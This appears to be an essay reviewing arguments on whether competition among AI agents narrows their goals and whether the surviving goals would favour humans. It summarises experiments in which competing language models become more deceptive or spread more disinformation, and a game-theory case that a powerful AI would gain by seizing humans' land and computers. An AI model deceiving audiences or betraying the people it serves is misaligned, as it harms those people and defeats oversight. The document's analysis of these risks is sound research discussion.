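Most of these pressures would remove some goals without favoring a particular one. If unscrupulous agents win, the survivors could still have goals as different as proving theorems, breeding roses and making paperclips. Indifference to value drift could even make goals more varied, because the fastest-growing agents would be the ones that let their successors have any goals. Locust-like values are the clearest case in which the winning trait is itself a final goal, so they are the best candidate for the single goal that Hanson and Hendrycks predict.

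Selection can turn instrumental goals into final ones, so agents could become locusts even if they did not start out that way. For example, a rose breeder that gathers computers only to grow roses will at some point stop gathering and start planting. If it also valued computers slightly for their own sake, it would stop slightly later and have more of them. If small changes like this kept appearing, each generation could be a little more locust-like than the last. Carlsmith describes this as a gradient of pressure toward locust-like values. Error-correcting codes would slow this process by making accidental changes rare, but they would not stop agents from learning new values or deliberately redesigning their successors.

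Carlsmith also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land, and strategy A may beat B, which beats C, which beats A. If the competitiveness of final goals works this way, the mix of goals could keep changing with conditions and never narrow to a small set.

### Coordination and defense

Wasteful races are easier to stop than locusts. Two countries that build huge arsenals out of fear of each other would both prefer smaller ones, so both gain from a treaty they can trust. Similarly, a utilitarian and a paperclip maker racing across the galaxies both want to have resources left over, and each would rather go slower if the other did too. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will make such agreements easier to keep.

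A locust would gain nothing from the treaty, because it wants to burn the galaxy and an arms race would suit it just as well. Showing it restraint is like cooperating with a player who always betrays. Everyone else could still agree to prevent anyone from building locusts or letting them grow, but that would require the kind of control over competition that Assadi's conditions describe.

Locusts might do little damage if defense in space is much easier than attack. One commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80 percent chance that defense is that much easier, and so estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value. This estimate treats the loss as total if attackers have the advantage and as zero otherwise. Carlsmith says people often confidently tell him that space favors defenders, but he remains unsure. The commenter also worried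 that a rush to launch the first probes would disadvantage agents who want more time to reflect.

### Valuing intelligence for its own sake

Selection might also favor a more ambitious final goal than consumption. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence itself have a systematic advantage. The idea comes from the British philosopher Nick Land, who holds that under selection, survival, resources and greater ability become final goals rather than just means to some unrelated end. In his view, intelligence becomes the main goal because it improves all the other means. The essay does not predict that the winners will be kind to humans.

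The essay also argues that a superintelligent paperclip maker may lose to rivals that aim directly at general ability, because maintaining its goal takes computation. It needs a concept of a paperclip that still applies after every radical change in its understanding of physics. It must also keep its goal after learning that the goal was an accident of its training, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable.

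The standard reply is that the paperclip maker can do science and gather computing power because these lead to more paperclips. In Arbital's thought experiment, aliens offer a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, although they do not care about paperclips. Arbital's strong form of the orthogonality thesis generalizes this, holding that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve the goal. The essay replies that an agent may pursue intelligence as a means for a while, but that this does not settle whether its motives would survive repeated self-modification and surprise.

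That is a reasonable question, but the essay doesn't estimate the size of the disadvantage or offer a model or experiment that could. The disadvantage could be tiny, since Shulman's probes used only a billionth of their data to carry their final goal, and a paperclip maker conquering a galaxy would rarely need to consult its exact definition of a paperclip. An AI that valued intelligence would also face the problem of changing concepts, because "intelligence" is at least as hard to define as "paperclip". As one commenter pointed out, a mind can become more intelligent in endlessly many different ways.

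The essay's evidence from humans is also indirect. Drives for status and exploration once led people into the next valley, and they now lead to rockets and particle colliders. This suggests that goals broaden as understanding grows, but not that people with broad goals outcompeted everyone else. A commenter replied that physics students learn quantum mechanics without changing their taste in art. Another answered that gaining or losing belief in God often changes what a person wants, so some changes in worldview matter much more than others. Several people noted that humans know their values came from evolution and still care about them.

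Other commenters argued that selection could favor less intelligence. Thinking uses energy, so competition should remove any intelligence whose benefits don't justify the energy it uses. Ants thrive with little intelligence, and small, simple programs that replicated quickly and copied useful tricks from one another might overwhelm a few more intelligent rivals. One reply was that humans, the best thinkers on Earth, also control most of its resources. Both sides could be right at different stages, since intelligence is more useful while there are new sources of energy to discover than once there are none.

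*orthogonality is expensive*, a summary of an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, differs from the essay in placing the disadvantage on agents that can pursue any goal. Such an agent has to learn about everything, while a specialist can ignore whatever does not affect its reward and exploit the patterns that recur in its work. If the specialist's advantage is large, the future might contain a great many specialized systems with different goals. The advantage would probably be smaller for an agent trying to take over a galaxy, which has to understand most of the world whatever it wants.

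The essay's largest concession is that an AI with a stupid goal might need to win only once, after which it could suppress all its rivals and rule as a singleton. The essay replies that such an AI would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for threats and police its own descendants. But a paperclip maker could do all that for the sake of paperclips, and with no rivals left, nothing would select against its goal. In the comments, the essay's author compared singletons to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their worlds for a time and then weakened and broke up. Those empires, however, fell while other powers existed or could form, which a successful singleton would prevent.

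The essay names results that would count against it, such as agents that optimize for intelligence regularly losing to agents with narrow goals in complex environments. But it reports no contests between such agents, so it has not yet supported its claim that narrow goals are a disadvantage.

Competition narrows final goals only to the extent that holding some of them is a disadvantage, and only if selection has time to act on that disadvantage. If a goal slows its holders' growth by a fraction c in each round of copying, the ratio of their numbers to their rivals' falls to about e^(−cn) of its starting value after n rounds. A disadvantage of 1 percent halves that ratio in about 70 rounds. A disadvantage of one part in a million takes about 700,000 rounds to do the same, which software could get through in a human lifetime if Hendrycks is right about its speed. At one part in a trillion,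 it takes about 700 billion rounds, and the competition may well be over by then.

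## Whether the surviving goals would be good for humans

If competition narrows the final goals of AI systems, the result could be good or bad for humans. Arguments about this often fail to distinguish three outcomes: AI systems might cooperate with one another, they might treat humans well, or the future might contain things humans value, such as happiness, friendship and art, even if no humans are left. Human-friendly values are those whose pursuit would be good for humans or for what humans care about, so they could lead to either of the last two outcomes.

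Cooperation among AI systems guarantees neither kind treatment of humans nor a valuable future. Humans, for example, cooperate on an enormous scale to slaughter pigs. Kind treatment of humans and a valuable future could also occur separately. A civilization of happy machines might have no humans in it, and AI systems might keep everyone on Earth comfortable while filling the rest of the galaxy with factories in which nobody feels anything.

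### How competition might produce kindness

In a December 2025 talk, Millidge asked what would happen to human values if trillions of AI systems competed and none took over. Millidge argued that competition produced human values in the first place, in reply to pessimists who expect it to strip away every value except growth. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight one another, so evolution favored affection and friendship. It also favored anger and envy, which lead people to punish cheats and restrain anyone who becomes too powerful. Societies then turned these drives into teachable ideals such as justice and charity. AI systems might develop similar values, especially language models, which already learn about these ideals from human writing.

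Millidge also doubts that competition makes everything alike. Plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has displaced the others. When one species becomes common, others gain by specializing against it, so its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. This is a good reason to doubt that goals would narrow to just one, but it doesn't show that the surviving goals would be good for humans, since nature's diversity includes parasites.

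The talk lists several conditions under which cooperative values evolve: roughly equal power, gains from trade, reputation, good communication, limited computation and some way to deter cheating. AI systems could meet most of these conditions with one another. They might exchange internal states directly, remember every past interaction and inspect one another's code for signs of deceit. Humans much weaker than these systems would be in a worse position.

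Humans would be less powerful than the AI systems. Millidge points out that an AI can be stronger than any other party without being stronger than all of them combined, so weaker parties can still join forces against it. But humans would benefit only if some coalition needed them. They might own the data centers at first, but a coalition of AI systems that could keep control of the data centers without human help would have little reason to include humans.

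Trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything, but it doesn't guarantee the weaker side a living. If ten cents' worth of computation can replace a day of human work, nobody will pay a person more than ten cents a day for it. Carlsmith expects human labor to become uncompetitive at almost everything, but he distinguishes labor from the values that direct it. If you hire a security guard to protect your children, the guard's labor serves your values. AI systems could likewise do all the work in pursuit of human aims, and humans would then live well even if they had no labor to trade.

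A simple game shows why reputation might fail as well. Two players deal with each other repeatedly, and in each round each can cooperate or betray the other. Suppose a player earns 3 in every round in which both cooperate and 5 in the round in which it betrays a trusting partner. After that it earns only 1 per round, because the partner never trusts it again. If δ is the chance that another round will follow, cooperation pays at least as well as betrayal when

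3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which is true whenever δ is at least one half. Now suppose that the player is a powerful AI and betrays a human by seizing the human's land and computers. With these it might earn 4 per round afterward instead of 1. Betrayal then pays better at every value of δ, so the long time horizons that Millidge counts in favor of cooperation would not protect the human.

Other AI systems might punish the betrayal, but only if they cared about humans or saw it as a sign of how the traitor would treat them. A farmer who slaughters cattle doesn't get a reputation for cheating business partners. Even among equals, the best way to cooperate depends on the setting. Millidge calls a forgiving form of tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move) the optimal strategy for repeated games. But *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reran a famous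 contest between computer strategies and found that several lesser-known entries did well when opponents were more varied and when moves sometimes went wrong.

Humans would also communicate far more slowly than AI systems, so Millidge suggests connecting human brains directly to computers. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because, with limited computation, they find it hard to work out when stealing would benefit them. An AI that could work this out would need the rule less, and it could do so most easily when the victim was slow and predictable.

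### Friendship and useful cooperation

In a comment on Millidge's talk, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguished friends, who care about you for your own sake, from those who cooperate only as long as it benefits them. Byrnes also thought that habits of cooperation would offer little protection, because a capable AI could drop them as easily as he had changed appointment calendars. He had used one kind for five years, but when someone suggested another, he thought about it a bit and switched.

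Millidge mostly agreed. Competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but it doesn't always, and cooperation among AI systems "doesn't have to involve humans". This is a large concession, because it leaves the optimistic case mainly as an argument that AI systems will cooperate with each other.

Once helping humans becomes a burden, selection favors AI systems that help only when they benefit over those that care about humans, because the former stop helping. Humans with nothing left to offer would therefore need AI systems that cared about them as a final goal, and those systems would need some protection against rivals that did not. Millidge partly addresses this by advising people to give as many AI systems as possible good values, which need not be identical, so that these systems can band together against the others. But the good values would then come from human designers,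 and competition would at best preserve them.

### Experiments with competing language models

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between competing versions. One training method taught a model to imitate the winning messages. Another, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. A larger model then checked for problems in messages about new products, candidates and news stories. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

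| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

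Nine of the ten rates of problem messages rose, but not all for the same reason. Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5 percent of the time, and its rate of disinformation nearly tripled. Llama's posts also became more popular but contained less disinformation, so a model could gain popularity without spreading more of it. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more persuasive, which suggests that some of the change was a side effect of training that gave no competitive advantage.

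El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people who had an age, income and education but no biography. Populism and misleading sales pitches increased again. On average, disinformation in elections did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. Competition can make models less honest, but how much depends on the model and on what the audience rewards.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) used selection instead of training. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered one arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a small chunk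 of text) they wrote. Agents with altered copies of successful prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. No agent knew the payment rules or learned how well it had done.

Across ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the market where mistakes cost money and fell from 37 to 10 percent in the one where writing cost money. Nobody rewarded wrong answers, but agents that wrote less also got fewer sums right. In a third set of runs, the experimenters removed two agents at random in each round, and accuracy went from 38 to 67 percent. That change was not statistically significant, but rewriting the prompts may have improved accuracy somewhat even without selection.

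The results partly support Boudry's comparison with dog breeding, since the market that paid for accuracy produced it. But the other market produced a harmful trait that nobody had chosen, because it accompanied a trait the market rewarded. Charging for text also narrowed the ancestry of the prompts, though the same model was behind every agent throughout. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened when agents disappeared at random.

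In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues had six models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios and then revise their own instructions. When the agents had permission to deceive, the Qwen model's win rate rose from 12 to 56 percent after revision, and its bids became more deceptive. Ying and colleagues call deception "evolutionarily stable", meaning that rare rival strategies could not displace it. However, each agent revised its instructions only once, which is too little to show stability. The models also made false claims in at least 80 percent of sessions before any revision, even without permission to deceive.

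Evidence on cooperation is mixed. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work in which Willis and colleagues simulated selection among agents based on ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cooperative strategies usually came to dominate. But Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent in OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent in Google's. The best predictor of a model's cooperation was the company that made it, so any general tendency to cooperate was weaker than the differences between developers.

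*Down with the Old orthogonality thesis, up with the New* reports tournaments in which a strategy of taking turns beat strategies that hoarded resources. The post presents this as refuting Bostrom's worry about AI systems that gather resources, but it doesn't give the games' rules or scores. A commenter objected that the players seemed to be equals, whereas a pharaoh could hoard successfully against any coalition of turn-takers. Even if the tournaments were sound, they would show little about how AI systems would treat much weaker humans.

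These experiments measured behavior over short runs, not final goals. A model that misleads a simulated customer may have no lasting goal that favors deception, and one that cooperates in a game may not care about the other player.

### What a future without humans might contain

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues against the view that evolution tends to make things better. The evolution of microbes into minds on Earth is weak evidence for that view, because observers exist only on planets where minds evolved. Even if life died out early on 99.9 percent of planets, observers would still find themselves on one of the others.

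Bostrom describes two ways in which competition could remove what people value, without claiming that either will happen. In the first, people who have copied their minds into computers begin to buy abilities from specialists. Someone might rent an arithmetic module, then a language module, and finally a module that makes personal decisions. More efficient rivals crowd out those who insist on doing everything themselves. The economy could end up richer and more complex than ours without anyone conscious in it. In the second, the workers are still conscious, but competition leaves them no time for humor, love, games or art.

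Many of our seemingly useless activities may have evolved as displays of health, status or wealth, like a peacock's tail. Future minds might need displays too, but Bostrom doubts that this would preserve the activities we care about. Digital minds could copy themselves without courtship, and an auditor might verify their qualities using fewer resources than a song or dance would take. Some displays also have no value in themselves, such as destroying valuable goods to prove one's wealth.

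Bostrom would consider it a disaster if agents that keep consciousness and play survived but their share of the world's resources steadily fell, because others would use up what could have supported worthwhile lives. He suggests taxing the outsourcing of mental work and subsidizing conscious minds, but thinks only a singleton could sustain these policies, because a lesser power that adopted them would fall behind its rivals.

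Putting off enjoyment, as Shulman's colonists do, would help only if the competition ended or slowed. Bostrom notes that some agents might survive only by suppressing their inclinations forever.

Carlsmith thinks a world of locust-like values might be worthless or full of suffering, but that people may underrate it. Locusts that spread between galaxies would probably need great intelligence, so knowledge could keep growing. If any mind that models itself and the world is conscious, such a world would also contain a lot of consciousness. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, which might or might not come with getting what one wants. He doubts that efficient design would produce much beauty, since missiles and factories have little of it. Cooperation might survive where it was useful, but probably without kindness to the weak. Competition might also keep producing new forms, as it does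 in nature, instead of filling the universe with copies of one thing.

This picture depends most on consciousness. Bostrom's specialist modules might do everything an intelligent agent does without forming a single mind that reflects on itself. If competition favors that arrangement, even a close link between self-reflection and consciousness would not preserve consciousness. Carlsmith regards the question as open. He thinks people should not simply let unrestrained competition run, because it could plausibly be very bad, but he also fears the controls needed to stop it.

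### Whether AI is a special case

Hanson thinks that the usual fears about AI values would apply to any descendants who differ from us. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As Hanson summarizes it, they argue that we can infer little about what a mind will want in new conditions from the process that shaped it. It is hard to predict what a trained AI will want once it is powerful enough to kill us, just as it would have been hard to predict that evolution would produce creatures who like ice cream and sex with contraception. They also argue that minds that feel joy are rare among possible minds, so AI systems will probably not feel it.

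Hanson objects that human descendants will also change through selection and training. If we divide future creatures into a small "us" and a much larger "them", the same reasoning implies that they will kill us. Some people answer that AI will change faster or that human desires are less flexible. Hanson replies that culture also changes human values quickly, and that the amount creatures experience matters, rather than the number of years that pass. He also doubts the premises, because he thinks joy may be common among minds, training may offer some clues to later goals, and people may have a long time to reward good behavior.

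The objection shows that change alone is not enough reason to fear AI. But AI systems and human descendants could still differ in how dangerous they are, depending on how much they change and in what ways. Human descendants would start with human brains and human childhoods, and even rapid cultural change might leave much of that in place.

In response to earlier versions of Hanson's argument, Carlsmith thought Hanson had not adequately shown that AI systems trained for human jobs would acquire human-like values, or that laws would still protect humans once AI systems held most of the power. But he took seriously the possibility that human values could drift until our descendants were as alien to us as a paperclip maker. If so, he argued, people who care about the future have a reason to worry about their descendants' values too, not a reason to stop worrying about AI. Hanson's prediction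 that selection will produce descendants who value only more descendants strengthens this reply.

Carlsmith is uneasy about trying to guide the values of future people, because it can resemble tyranny. One common argument against it is that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values. Carlsmith replies that almost any beings would be glad of whatever process gave them their values, even beings who wanted to create as much suffering as possible. He suggests asking instead whether the Greeks would approve of our values after full reflection. If Aristotle could have come to see that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But he would have had a reason to want more influence over our values if no amount of reflection could have reconciled him to them.
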